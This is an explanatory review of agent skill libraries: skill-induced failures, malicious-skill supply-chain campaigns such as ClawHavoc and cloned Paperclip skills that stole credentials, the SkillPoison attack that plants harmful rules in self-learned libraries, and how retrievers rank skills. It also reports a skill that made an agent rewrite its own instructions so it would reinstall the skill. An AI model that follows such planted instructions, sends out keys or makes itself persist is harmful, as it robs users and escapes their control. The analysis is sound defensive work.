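An agent can omit a required feature when a skill's example is incomplete. One task required a program that answers questions from a set of documents and lets users change both the search settings and the language model. The skill's example had options only for the search settings. The agent copied those options and left out the one for the model, so the program failed a test.

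One of the environment failures occurred in a task to add a file to openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets. The project's copy of the library was old and did not run properly. The agent installed a newer copy elsewhere and tested its work with that. The verifier used the project's copy, where the new file did not work. In the reference run, the agent repaired the old copy.

Only two failures came from a skill that should not have been applied. In one, a skill for building applications made the agent treat maintenance of a programming library as out of scope, and the agent never created the example files the task required.

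The study found only two failures of this kind partly because the researchers had removed dissimilar skills before the runs began, and the agent could decline to load any that remained. A library whose retriever filters poorly might produce many more. Still, the result shows that agents can fail in many ways even after skills on the wrong subject are screened out.

Implementation faults account for 69 of the 87 failures in which another skill succeeded, but only 17 of the 38 in which the agent succeeded without a skill. When a skill causes an agent to fail at a task it could have done unaided, a misplaced file or a changed environment is therefore a much more common cause than the overall figures suggest.

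### A ratio where the task required a percentage

One task in the study asked for a country's net exports, its exports minus its imports, as a percentage of GDP. Take an invented country that exports goods worth $300 billion, imports $200 billion and has a GDP of $2,000 billion. The right calculation is

(300 − 200) / 2,000 × 100 = 5

With the skill under examination, the agent left off the last step:

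(300 − 200) / 2,000 = 0.05

The values in the spreadsheet were about 100 times too small, and the agent failed the task. In the reference run, the same model used the same data but multiplied the ratio by 100. The model could evidently do the calculation, so the skill is a more likely cause, though one pair of runs can't rule out a chance error. Dong and colleagues print both formulas but not the skill's wording, so it isn't clear whether the skill recommended a ratio or only included one in an example.

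A reviewer who reads that skill before installing it might well find nothing wrong. Spreadsheet programs store 5% as 0.05 and display it as "5%" when the cell has a percentage format, so working in ratios is good practice in many workbooks. It is an error only when the task requires the number 5 in the cell. Semantic correctness, C(s, t), depends on both the skill and the task, so a reviewer can't judge it from the skill alone.

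The same is true of the other examples. The workflow template gave GitHub's normal folder, and the options listed for the question-answering program were all useful. To notice the problems, a reviewer would have had to imagine a task that named another folder or required another option. Omissions are particularly easy to overlook because there is no faulty line to find.

Whether a skill like this is incorrect or misapplied depends on the scope given in its description, and many descriptions are too vague to determine which. For example, "Use for spreadsheet analysis" doesn't specify which percentage convention the skill assumes.

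A case in the revised SkillsBench shows how hard it can be to tell which convention is right. An agent had to calculate the mass of an object from a 3D scan. It had written itself a skill that included a warning that the coordinates were in millimeters and a script to convert them. A fresh session of the agent ran the script without questioning it and got an answer that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, although every other step was correct. The curated skill for the task included a warning against assuming millimeters, but ten days later the maintainers changed the verifier to accept the millimeter reading too.

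### Successes that cost too much

For the 182 costly successes, Dong and colleagues divided the tokens and the time used with the skill by those of the reference run. If r_tok and r_time are these ratios, a case counted when

min(r_tok, r_time) > 1 and max(r_tok, r_time) > 2

Both therefore had to rise, and at least one had to more than double. The reference run used no skill in 128 of the cases, so the evidence that skills add cost is more direct than the evidence that they cause failures.

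Extra work was the main cause, in 114 cases. The agent tested or debugged more than the task needed in 67 of them, overcomplicated what it built in 30, and explored the project at length in 17. Another 46 cases came from the amount of text in the context window, nearly always the body of SKILL.md. In the remaining 22, the agent had to install or repair software that the skill led it to use.

The invented `database-migration` skill could cause the same problem. Its last step is to run all tests, which is sensible in a small project but may take hours in a large one, even if the task only adds a single column. However, the study counts extra testing as waste whenever the reference run also passed, and doesn't count the errors it might catch on other tasks. Han and colleagues found that a skill for the testing tool Vitest raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41 points, mainly because it made the agent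 install the tool and run the tests. The other three combinations usually did so without being told and gained no consistent benefit.

### How far the findings reach

The 307 cases do not show how often skills cause failures, because Dong and colleagues looked for harm, chose skills that would make it easier to find, and kept only cases they could explain. Dividing 307 by the 20,664 possible comparisons gives 1.5%, which means little because the comparisons overlap and the researchers removed duplicates only from the 307. The study is useful for learning how skills cause failures. The benchmarks are a better guide to how often they do, although none of them includes skills and tasks in the proportions that real users encounter.

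Curated skills helped by more than 16 points on average in both versions of SkillsBench, which is strong evidence that good skills are worth having. But the way the benchmark's tasks and skills were selected favors skills. Its maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter for quality. By the team's own scoring, the chosen skills averaged 10.1 points out of 12, against 6.2 for public skills in general. Li, Liu and colleagues themselves call this an optimistic scenario. An average gain also doesn't help a company whose agents repeat one task all day if the skill makes them worse at that task.

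Stronger models may resist bad guidance, but this is harder to settle. In the percentage and workflow examples, the user's request was explicit, so a more careful model could have noticed the conflict and followed the user. The worst loss on any SkillsBench task also shrank from 39.3 points in February to 7.4 in June. The models tested in June were mostly newer, but the tasks and the number of models had changed too.

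But *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found in October that the problem persisted. The study tested GPT-5.5 and two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, each with three kinds of agent software. On 32 of 87 tasks (36.78%), the same skills helped some of the nine combinations of model and software and hurt others. In some runs, the recommended procedure was a hindrance because the agent struggled to follow or adapt it. A skill that works with one model therefore needs retesting with the next, even a stronger one.

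Greater ability also helps only when the agent can discover the error. A model can compare a skill's folder with the one named in the task, but it can't detect expired rates in a budget skill from the task alone.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the strongest models, and nobody has yet repeated the August study with their successors. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), published in November, proposes a test of current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Chinese developers but does not yet report results. Agents would do research tasks in materials science and biology with no skill, with a curated skill, or with whatever they chose from an installed library.

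## How a bad skill spreads through shared libraries

In the failures described so far, one agent loaded a skill and got its own task wrong. Propagation is the process by which a fault in one skill goes on to affect other agents and tasks. It has five main routes:

- Many agents load the same skill from a shared library.
- People copy the skill into other libraries, where it gains new users.
- Somebody changes the skill after users have installed it.
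- Another skill calls or recommends it.
- Agents write skills from their own past work and add them to a common library.

An honest mistake can travel along any of these routes as easily as an attack.

### How many tasks one skill can harm

For one skill in one library, a simple formula gives the expected damage:

harmed tasks = tasks × chance of retrieval × chance the agent follows the skill × chance of harm

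Take an invented example. Agents that share a library carry out 1,000,000 tasks in a year. They retrieve and load a faulty database skill in 0.5% of them, follow its faulty step in 80% of those cases, and do damage in 10% of the cases where they follow it:

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 400

The agents load the skill 5,000 times, follow it 4,000 times and harm 400 tasks. At the same rates, a programmer whose agent does 1,000 tasks a year would expect 0.4 harmed tasks a year, and could easily use the skill for two years without seeing anything go wrong. The people best placed to report the fault may therefore never encounter it, even though it is common across the library.

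Multiplying the chances gives an exact result if each one covers only tasks that passed the previous step. In practice the numbers are likely to come from different sources, such as a retriever's log, a benchmark and a security test, and multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose that following the skill would do harm in 500 of the 5,000 tasks that load it. If agents follow it in 80% of those 500, the same rate as in the rest, they harm 400. If a careful model detects the conflict and follows the skill in only 20% of them, the number falls to 100. It rises to 500 if the agent always follows the skill in the dangerous tasks because they match it so closely, as seems to have happened with the workflow template in Han and colleagues' tests.

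The tasks also tend to fail together, because every agent reads the same text and many use the same model. This leaves the average at 400 harmed tasks a year but greatly widens the range of outcomes. If tasks failed independently, the yearly total would almost always fall between 340 and 460. Suppose instead that the skill is harmless until a software library it relies on changes version, which happens in one year out of ten, and that every agent following the skill that year fails. The average is still 400, but nine years out of ten have no harmed tasks and one has 4,000.

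Counting tasks can also be a poor way to measure the loss. A skill that steals a developer's keys needs to succeed only once on each machine. The thief may then use the keys to alter other people's skills, and the formula doesn't account for this later tampering.

### ClawHavoc

Attackers can make a malicious skill more likely to be retrieved by publishing it under many names. Several accounts did this in early 2026 on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to January 27. On January 31, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account, hightower6eu. To publish on ClawHub, they needed only a GitHub account at least a week old.

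The skills looked like ordinary utilities, such as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarizers and finance tools. Most included instructions to install another program, which was malware. On Macs it stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and disclosed the campaign on February 1. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) attributes 335 skills to the main campaign and six to other attacks. Twenty-nine of the 341 had names that imitated ClawHub's own, so a user could install one by mistyping.

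Published counts of the episode range from 335 to 1,184. The researchers looked at different dates and included different things:

| Count | Source and date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 335 | Koi, February 1 | Skills on ClawHub that belonged to the main campaign |
| 341 | Koi, February 1 | All malicious skills found in the same audit |
| 1,184 | Antiy CERT, February 5 | Malicious packages in ClawHub's history, removed ones included, from 12 accounts |
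| 824 | Koi, February 16 | Malicious skills found as the registry grew to more than 10,700 |

Antiy's figure is the highest mainly because it covers packages that ClawHub had already deleted. It also includes attacks that Koi had kept separate from ClawHavoc, such as a fake weather assistant that stole the keys for paid AI services. The 1,184 that Li, Wu and colleagues cite as the size of one campaign is better read as a total for the registry up to that week. The count for hightower6eu also depends heavily on the method. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) found 314 malicious skills from that account on February 2, and three days later Antiy found 677 in the historical records. Snyk's figure of 76 from the same week is far lower because it covers only skills confirmed by hand.

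The security company Acronis's count of 575 malicious skills overlaps with Antiy's, so adding the two would count many of the same skills twice. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* attributes 334 of the 575 to the account hightower6eu and 199 to sakaen736jih. Together these accounts make up 93% of Acronis's total, and they are also the two largest on Antiy's list. Pogorelec (2026) reported Acronis's count in November 2026, in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, but the later date is not evidence of a second wave, because SecurityWeek's *Hugging Face, ClawHub Abused for Malware Distribution* had covered Acronis's work on ClawHub months before.

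Separate evidence suggests that malicious skills became more common during the year. The number that the security company ESET blocked rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026 (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*), though the number of public skills was also growing quickly.

### Copies in other libraries

The security company Trend Micro found malicious skills from ClawHub on two other registries, SkillsMP and skills.sh, and in a GitHub repository. Ordinary users and registries copy skills all the time, so a malicious skill can spread without an attacker copying it.

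*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) uses the revision history of SKILL.md files on GitHub to reconstruct how skills spread between repositories. The data cover 2,193,119 adoptions, or instances of a repository acquiring a skill, over the format's first ten months. Half of all SKILL.md files on GitHub are exact copies of another file. One skill, `web-design-guidelines`, reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies.

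People usually copy a whole catalog of skills rather than one at a time, so a bad skill can arrive among dozens of good ones in a project whose owner never chose it. Almost all copies come from a few repositories, which GitHub stars hardly help to identify. Seddik built a model that predicts which repositories others will copy from. Reviewing the 100 repositories it ranked highest would have kept out 14.9% of the high-risk skills that other projects went on to adopt, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. Even a list drawn up in hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of these adoptions, because roughly half involved new skills. "High-risk" here describes what a skill can do, such as run a bundled program, and most such skills may be harmless.

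The reconstruction is better at showing where copies pass through than where they began. When an installer had recorded a copy's source, Seddik's method identified that source in only 26.7% of the cases checked. The method attributes copied skills to the earlier repository that held the most of them, which is usually a catalog rather than the skill author's own project.

People also rewrite skills as they borrow them, so exact copies are only part of the problem. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) describes a program that compares skills' headers, prose and code to find reworked versions too. Among 137,470 skills, 66.8% resembled at least one other, and 95% of the matching pairs had different authors. Starting from 938 skills with security-relevant code, the researchers traced 6,376 related skills by 2,301 authors. These are candidates for inspection, since rewriting may have removed the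 dangerous part from some of them.

### Changes after installation

A registry ties install counts and rankings to a skill's listing, even though the files behind that listing can change. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents an attacker who exploited this in July 2026. On July 2, the attacker copied all of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organization with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on July 5, still identical to the originals, and began to collect installs.

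On July 11 the attacker altered the skills. An agent that followed the new instructions could run a program that sent the attacker keys and passwords for cloud services, code repositories and databases. The family of skills was eighth on the site's trending list that day and was still trending on August 1, when Zenity noticed it. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

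The skills were still clean on July 5, so a careful reviewer would have approved them that day. Anyone who installed them then would have received the altered files only through an update or a fresh install, so the early installs helped the attacker mainly by making the listing look popular. Pinning a skill to a reviewed version keeps out the altered files but also blocks later corrections.

In its announcement of the research, Zenity (2026) described another malicious skill that went undetected for several months, passed 250,000 installs, and entered the top 150 of a popular registry. Zenity sells security for AI agents and released a free skill-testing service the same day, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the removals by Vercel and GitHub support its account of the cloned skills.

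### Downloads, installs and victims

The cloned skills had more than 1.7 million installs by the time they were removed. Zenity says it does not know how many people were robbed, and the install count does not measure that.

A download is one transfer of a skill's files, which may go to a user, a security scanner or another registry making a copy. An install is one installer run counted by the registry, so a person who sets up a skill on three machines adds three installs. A confirmed victim is someone for whom there is evidence that the harmful code ran or that an agent carried out the harmful instruction. Many people who install a harmful skill never become victims because their agent never loads it or never reaches the harmful step.

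The 1.7 million figure also combines installations of several skills from one repository. Six of them were on the trending list on July 11, and individual counters later approached 300,000. If everyone had installed all six, the total would represent about 300,000 installations of the set. Some of those would be repeat installations by the same user, and some date from before July 11, when the skills were still clean.

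The public figures for ClawHavoc are download counts. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* reports almost 7,000 downloads for the account hightower6eu, while Antiy counted 14,285 for 60 packages from another account that were still online on February 5. Neither number shows how many users ran the malware. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR, a firm that sells security products, said in June 2026 that a harmless fake skill it had published as a demonstration had reached about 26,000 agents.

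### Skills that lead to other components

A skill can also spread harm through the other skills and packages it relies on. The invented `database-migration` skill might direct the agent to a second skill for making backups, and that skill might install a Python package. A fault in the package then affects everyone who uses the first skill, although nothing in the first skill's folder mentions the package.

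Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, mapped such links for 1.43 million public skills. Skills have no standard way to declare what they depend on, so the team built a program that searches headers, instructions and scripts for evidence of dependencies, then follows each link to the next skill or package and repeats the search. Of the skills they examined, 8.92% depended on other skills, 15.48% on software packages and 22.25% on outside services.

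More than 70% of the packages in these chains came in through another skill rather than the one the user had chosen. The team then looked at links to skills with security-relevant features, a category wider than malware. Between 60% and 78% of these links were indirect, depending on the feature, so a reviewer who read only the first skill would have missed them. About 59% of the skills also shared their name with at least one other, and an agent that looks up a recommended skill by name alone may load someone else's skill instead.

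The cloned Paperclip skills used this route. Several of them referred agents to another skill in the family, which led to the altered setup guide. An agent could therefore reach the harmful instructions by starting from a skill whose own text was harmless.

### What removal from a registry undoes

When a registry removes a skill, nobody else can install it from that listing. In the exposure formula, the chance of retrieval drops to zero for people who have not installed the skill and stays the same for those who have. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that users of the cloned skills had to delete their copies by hand. Even deletion may not be enough, since one skill in Zenity's research had the agent change its standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill.

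Removing a skill from a library also leaves copies elsewhere in place. Jia and colleagues found copies of `clawhub1`, one of the skills on Koi's February list, in a public GitHub repository and reported them to its developers. Removal doesn't recover stolen passwords either, so Zenity advises anyone who may have run the malware to replace every key it could have read.

Software packages have the same weaknesses, but their users have better tools to deal with them. A package has a registered name and version number, and projects usually list the packages they use in a machine-readable file. After a warning about one version, a developer's tools can check the file for it. Copied skills often lose the record of where they came from, so tools may have nothing to check a warning against.

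Detection was also faster for packages than for skills in the one case that allows a close comparison. The attacker behind the Paperclip clones put two packages with similar malware on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills stayed up for three weeks. The comparison covers only one attacker, but the malware was much the same in both places, so the difference probably has more to do with how closely people were watching than with how well the attacker hid it.

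Removing harmful code quickly does not always prevent damage. SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, describes an altered extension for the code editor VS Code that was available for about 18 minutes. GitHub named it as the origin of an intrusion in which attackers took roughly 3,800 of the company's internal repositories.

A vulnerable or incorrect skill usually needs to be corrected rather than removed, but corrections often don't reach existing copies. Seddik found that only 20.9% of skill copies follow a later edit of their source. An earlier study found that 47% to 84% of copied code files adopt security fixes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since people have more reason to adopt a security fix than a change of wording. But if Brown updated the rates in his budget skill, most existing copies would probably keep using the old ones. Not following edits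 also protects a copy if its source later becomes malicious, which slows some attacks.

### Libraries that agents write themselves

In some systems, agents add to the library on their own. After a task, the agent or a second model reads the record of the work, picks out what seems to have helped and saves it as a skill. Agents with similar tasks later load that skill. In 2023, the Minecraft agent Voyager built a skill library this way for its own use.

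The risky step is turning one case into a general rule. In another invented example, an agent adds a column to a test database without making a backup, because the data are disposable. All the tests pass, and the saved skill reads, "Apply the change directly. No backup is needed." The record is accurate and the decision was sound, but the skill omits the reason for it, so the next agent to load it may change a customer database without a backup.

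A lucky success can have the same effect. Suppose a test fails, then passes when the agent reruns it without changing anything. If the agent saves "Rerun failing tests until they pass" as a skill, later agents will use it to ignore real errors. In both examples, the verifier approved the result because it checked only whether the task came out right. In the notation used earlier, C(s, t) was true for the task t that produced the skill s, but nobody tested it for other tasks.

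An attacker can deliberately cause such overgeneralization. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on systems that learn skills from successful work. Two earlier attacks, which relied on visibly bad examples, got the harmful behavior into the saved skill intact in only 3 of 36 attempts. The systems kept part of the behavior in nine attempts and rejected the other 24. The researchers' own attack used only records of correctly completed tasks and had a success rate of 95.71%. The behavior it spread was correct in the original tasks but harmful in others, so checking each record for errors would not have exposed it.

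That rate depends on the strong assumption that the attacker can choose which past successes the system learns from and attach notes to them, though not change the records themselves. An outsider would rarely have that much control over a company's private library. A library that accepts work records from many users is more exposed, since some of those users could be hostile.

Zhang and colleagues also found that one isolated success often produced no general rule, because the systems they tested looked for patterns that recurred across several tasks. A system that saves a skill after a single success, as Voyager could, lacks this protection. Even if a library requires repeated success, a bad rule can build a good record once agents start using it. In the invented calculation at the start of this section, agents followed the faulty skill 4,000 times and came to no harm in 3,600 of them, so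 a library that ranked skills by success rate would score it at 90%.

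## What skill retrieval measures and why it leaves correctness unchecked

A faulty skill does no harm until an agent loads it. In a large library, the retriever's ranking determines which skills the agent can choose from. Retrievers rank skills by relevance, meaning how well a skill's text matches the task, and do not run the skills or test their instructions.

### Why large libraries need a retriever

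An agent given a whole skill library uses more tokens as the library grows. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) varied library size for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex on SkillsBench tasks. With full access to 500 skills, the agent used an average of 1.93 million tokens per task, and with 2,000 skills it used 5.84 million. When a retriever gave it at most eight skills, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 million at every library size tested.

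Full access also hurt the agent's results in the larger libraries. At 200 skills, the agent's average reward (a score from 0 to 100 based on the verifier's tests it passed) was 32.5 with full access and 32.1 with the team's retriever. At 2,000 skills, it was 26.7 with full access and 31.3 with the retriever. But a simpler retriever that ranked skills only by similarity did worse than full access at all four sizes. Retrieval therefore saves tokens more reliably than it improves results, and a library of about 200 skills may not need it.

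### From a task to a few skills

An embedding model turns every skill into a vector in advance and does the same for a task when it arrives. If e(t) is the task's vector and e(s) a skill's, the skill's relevance is their cosine similarity, the measure that Dong and colleagues used to compare skills with each other:

rel(t, s) = cos(e(t), e(s))

Many retrievers also count the words that the task and the skill share, which helps when a task names a particular file or command. The highest-scoring skills go on to the next step. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps 20 out of about 80,000.

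A second model, the reranker, then reads the task together with each candidate and scores the pair again. This is more accurate but too slow to run on a whole library. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) reports about 21 milliseconds per task for a small embedding model and 831 for a reranker of the same size with 20 candidates.

Retrievers work much better when they search a skill's instructions as well as its description. In the collection that Zheng and colleagues used, the median description had 21 words and the median set of instructions had 704. When they withheld the instructions from three standard retrieval systems, the share of tasks with a suitable skill ranked first fell by 37 to 44 percentage points.

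The next step adds skills that the task needs but does not mention. Liu, Li and colleagues link two skills when the output of one can serve as the input of the other, and a language model proposes further links. The retriever starts from the best matches and repeatedly passes part of their score along the links:

new score = α × initial match + (1 − α) × score received from linked skills

Suppose α is 0.5 and a task matches a migration skill with a score of 1 and a backup skill with a score of 0. If the two are linked only to each other, their scores settle at 0.67 and 0.33, so the backup skill now has a chance of being selected. The direction of the links matters. When the researchers let scores flow only from prerequisites to the skills that use them, average reward fell from 34.4 to 25.3, below the 29.3 achieved with no links.

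Links can also promote a bad skill. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that their graph cannot mark a skill as deprecated and that passing scores along its links can amplify an outdated one. The graph also doesn't change in response to how well the skills work for agents. *SE-GoS* (2026), a September follow-up, updates the links using records of agents' runs.

Finally, the retriever fits its selection into the context window. Graph of Skills returns at most eight skills, with up to 2,400 characters from each and 12,000 in total. The agent also gets the location of each full file, but it may act on the excerpt alone.

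### What the metrics reward

A fourth system, by Zeng, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Group of Skills*, returns small groups of skills with a role for each. All four teams measured how well their systems find skills, but they rewarded different things:

| Source | Retrieval metric | A system scores well when | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Hit@1 | A skill labelled as suitable for the task ranks first | 76.0% |
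| Kang and colleagues | NDCG@10 | The labelled skills rank high among the first ten | 87.7 out of 100 |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Dependency-pair co-recovery | Two skills linked as prerequisite and user are both retrieved | 0.654 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Must-hit rate | The final selection includes the skills that annotators tied to the task's stated requirements | 1.00 |

Hit@1 gives full credit for one suitable skill even when the task needs several. Zheng and colleagues' main system had a Hit@1 of 74.5% on tasks that needed more than one skill, but it placed the full set in the top ten for only 35.3% of them. NDCG@10 depends on rank. For a task with one labelled skill at rank r, it is 1 / log₂(r + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

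For SkillRet's test set, Claude Opus 4.6 read the names and descriptions of one to three skills and wrote a request that would need them. Those skills were then labelled as the right answers. A language model and three human experts checked that each request suited its skills, but the experts saw only the skill's name and description with the model's reasoning. No one carried out the request with the skill. A labelled skill with a wrong step in its body therefore still counts as the right answer, and a retriever loses points for ranking a better skill above it.

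All the groups except Kang and colleagues used task results as a main measure of their systems, and task results depend on whether skills work. Zheng and colleagues ran four agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 75 tasks. The average success rate was 14.9% without skills, 27.6% with the single skill their system ranked first, and 32.7% with the labelled skills. Their retriever thus delivered about 70% of the benefit of the labelled skills, which is good evidence that relevance is worth measuring. But a benchmark average describes the retriever as a whole. When a user's agent later retrieves a skill that was not in the benchmark, the skill's retrieval score includes no test result for that skill.

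### How Group of Skills works

Zeng and colleagues observe that even well-chosen skills can leave an agent unsure where to start. Before any task arrives, their program forms small groups, each with a lead skill and up to two linked supporting skills. It gives the supporting skills roles such as prerequisite, formatter or checker.

The program uses fixed rules to extract the technologies, file formats, operations and constraints mentioned in a task. It then scores the groups of skills and chooses an anchor group, whose lead skill becomes the agent's starting point. It can add up to two support groups that cover more of the task or link to the groups already chosen. From all these groups, it selects at most four skills, shows up to 1,800 characters of each, and arranges everything under fixed headings.

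Take an invented task: "Remove the fax column from the customer table. Make a `pg_dump` backup so that we can restore it, and save the change as a `.sql` file." (`pg_dump` is a backup program for the database PostgreSQL.) In simplified form, the agent might receive:

```
START    database-migration
SUPPORT  postgres-tools (prerequisite)
CHECK    pg_dump, .sql
AVOID    none identified
DEBT     none
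```

START names the skill to use first, and SUPPORT lists the other selected skills and their roles. CHECK lists requirements found in the task's text. AVOID lists anything that the task or the selected skills explicitly rule out. The skills' own text comes with these fields.

The program scores a group on eight features, none of which measures whether a skill has ever worked: relevance, coverage of the task's terms, a match with named technologies, support for visible checks, links to other skills, redundancy, explicit conflicts, and length.

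### What coverage debt leaves out

The last field, DEBT, reports what Zeng and colleagues call coverage debt. Let R(t) be the requirements that the program can confidently recognize in task t, and M(s) the terms that appear in skill s's name or the part of its text shown to the agent. For a selection of skills B,

D(t, B) = R(t) without any term in M(s) for some s in B

If the task names `pg_dump` and `.sql` but the selected skills mention only `.sql`, the debt is `pg_dump`. The program then tries to add at most two skills that mention the missing terms, and lists any terms still missing. It counts only text that the agent can see, which prevents one kind of false assurance.

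Mentioning a term clears it from the debt, whatever the skill says about it. Suppose `database-migration` tells the agent to remove the column, save the command as a `.sql` file and then run `pg_dump`. Both terms appear, so the debt is empty. But the backup doesn't contain the fax numbers that the user wanted to be able to restore.

One of the study's runs, with GPT-5.4, shows that an empty debt can mean little. The task was to analyze protein data in a spreadsheet. CHECK contained only the file format `xlsx`, and DEBT was empty. The decisive instruction, in a supporting skill also named `xlsx`, was to run a recalculation script after writing formulas. The agent did so and passed all six tests. In the comparison run, Graph of Skills retrieved the same skill but showed only the top of the file, which was mostly about formatting. That agent never ran the script, left the cells without computed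 values and failed three tests. The requirement `xlsx` was covered in both runs because the skill's name alone is enough to cover it.

Zeng and colleagues describe coverage as evidence about words and write that it "does not certify that the instructions are correct". They also state that the method does not filter out unsafe skills or verify semantic correctness, and that it could amplify bad skills already in a library. They recommend using it with library curation, policy checks and task-level monitoring.

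The perfect must-hit rate also warrants caution because it comes from 40 requirements in ten tasks that the researchers had used to tune the scoring. The first version of the system reached only 0.73 on them. On the 87 SkillsBench tasks, which the researchers kept separate, GPT-5.4's average reward was 39.4 with Group of Skills and 35.7 with Graph of Skills. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 10.4 points, so the advantage could be due to chance.

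### When the library has little that fits

Zeng and colleagues also tested the methods on Terminal-Bench 2. They used a general library of 2,000 skills and added none for these tasks, so many of the tasks may have had no suitable skill. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| Model | No skills | Similarity search | Graph of Skills | Group of Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
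| GPT-5.4 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 46.1 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 54.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 42.3 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.5 | 32.2 | 33.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 28.5 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.3 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 42.7 |

On all six models, agents using similarity search or Graph of Skills scored 3.0 to 7.1 points lower than agents with no skills. Agents using Group of Skills scored 3.0 to 7.9 points higher than agents with no skills. The standard deviation across the three runs was between 2 and 6 points, so the smaller gaps could be chance, but the direction for each method was the same on every model.

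The losses are a strong argument against retrieving skills by default. A retriever ranks skills relative to each other, so without a minimum score it will return the top-ranked skill even when nothing in the library is suitable. On SkillsBench, where the library held many skills written for the tasks, the same two methods raised the same models' scores by 3.1 to 10.5 points. Whether retrieval helped or hurt depended heavily on what the library contained.

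Both methods still beat giving the agent the whole library, which lowered scores by 6.4 to 10.1 points. There was no loss in other tests with larger libraries. With similarity search over 16,783 skills, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8% on 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 65.5% without skills, and the cost per run fell from $0.86 to $0.78. Kang and colleagues passed a skill to the agent only if its cosine score was at least 0.30, which may have kept out some poor matches. In the tests by Liu, Ji and colleagues described earlier, retrieved skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by almost 4 points.

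The gains from Group of Skills are harder to interpret, because an unsuitable library should offer little benefit. Part of the gain may come from the fixed headings, which remind the agent of the task's requirements whatever skills accompany them. If no group qualifies, the program also tells the agent to work from the task alone. On SkillsBench, presenting Graph of Skills' selection under the new headings raised GPT-5.4's reward from 35.7 to 37.2, but the researchers report no such comparison for Terminal-Bench 2. Agents with Group of Skills also worked 19% to 46% longer than agents without skills. The extra time alone cannot explain the gain, because agents using similarity search also took longer and their scores fell.

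All these systems drew on the same skills and none had tested them, which is the important point for a supply chain. Better selection can make a library more useful on average and still return a skill with a dangerous step.

### Why relevance cannot establish correctness

The case against treating relevance as a sign of correctness can be set out in three steps:

1. A retriever's score depends only on certain features of the task's text and the skill's text.
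2. A correct skill and an incorrect one can share those features.
3. Skills that share those features get the same score, so the score cannot separate the correct skill from the incorrect one.

The third step follows from the first two. The first is true by design of the systems described here, since each computes its score from vectors, shared words or links between skills. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on the second step.

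Consider two versions of the invented migration skill, for the task of removing the fax column. They contain the same sentences in a different order. All the numerical scores here are invented:

| | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Back up, then remove the column | Remove the column, then back up |
| Cosine similarity to the task | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Shared-word score | 0.41 | 0.41 |
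| Coverage debt | None | None |
| Semantic correctness, C(s, t) | True | False |

The shared-word scores must be equal if the method ignores word order, as the default first search in Group of Skills does. An embedding model responds to order, so its scores may differ slightly, but they need not place the safe order closer to the task. Here the faulty version ranks first by 0.01, so any minimum score that excludes it also excludes the correct one.

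Research on code search suggests that such cases are common. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoQuIR*, tested 23 retrievers on pairs of programs that did the same job, one good and one flawed. In one pair, the functions differed in the length of the encryption key they created, 2,048 bits or an unsafe 1,024. The researchers measured how often a retriever scored the better program higher:

preference accuracy = pairs with the better program ahead / all pairs

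Even leading retrievers often failed to tell buggy or insecure code from sound code, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The models tested included OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which Graph of Skills uses to match skills with tasks. Skills are mostly prose, so the results may not apply exactly, but one wrong number or misplaced line can make a skill faulty just as easily.

Geng and colleagues also found that training on examples labelled for quality improved preference accuracy by up to 20–30% without making the results less relevant. This suggests that some flaws leave traces in the text that a retriever can learn to detect. A retrieval score may therefore carry some information about correctness, even though a high score doesn't guarantee that a skill is correct.

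### Do rerankers that read the full text escape?

A reranker that reads both versions of the migration skill can detect that one makes the backup too late. The two versions then differ in a feature available to the reranker, so the second premise fails for this pair. The objection is sound here and for many other errors that are visible in the text.

A "full-text" reranker may process only part of a skill. SkillRouter's reranker takes in at most 2,000 characters of a skill's body. The median body is 704 words, so this is probably less than half of a typical skill, and a wrong step near the end is cut off. Longer input limits would solve this, and several of the embedding models that Kang and colleagues tested can already process whole skills.

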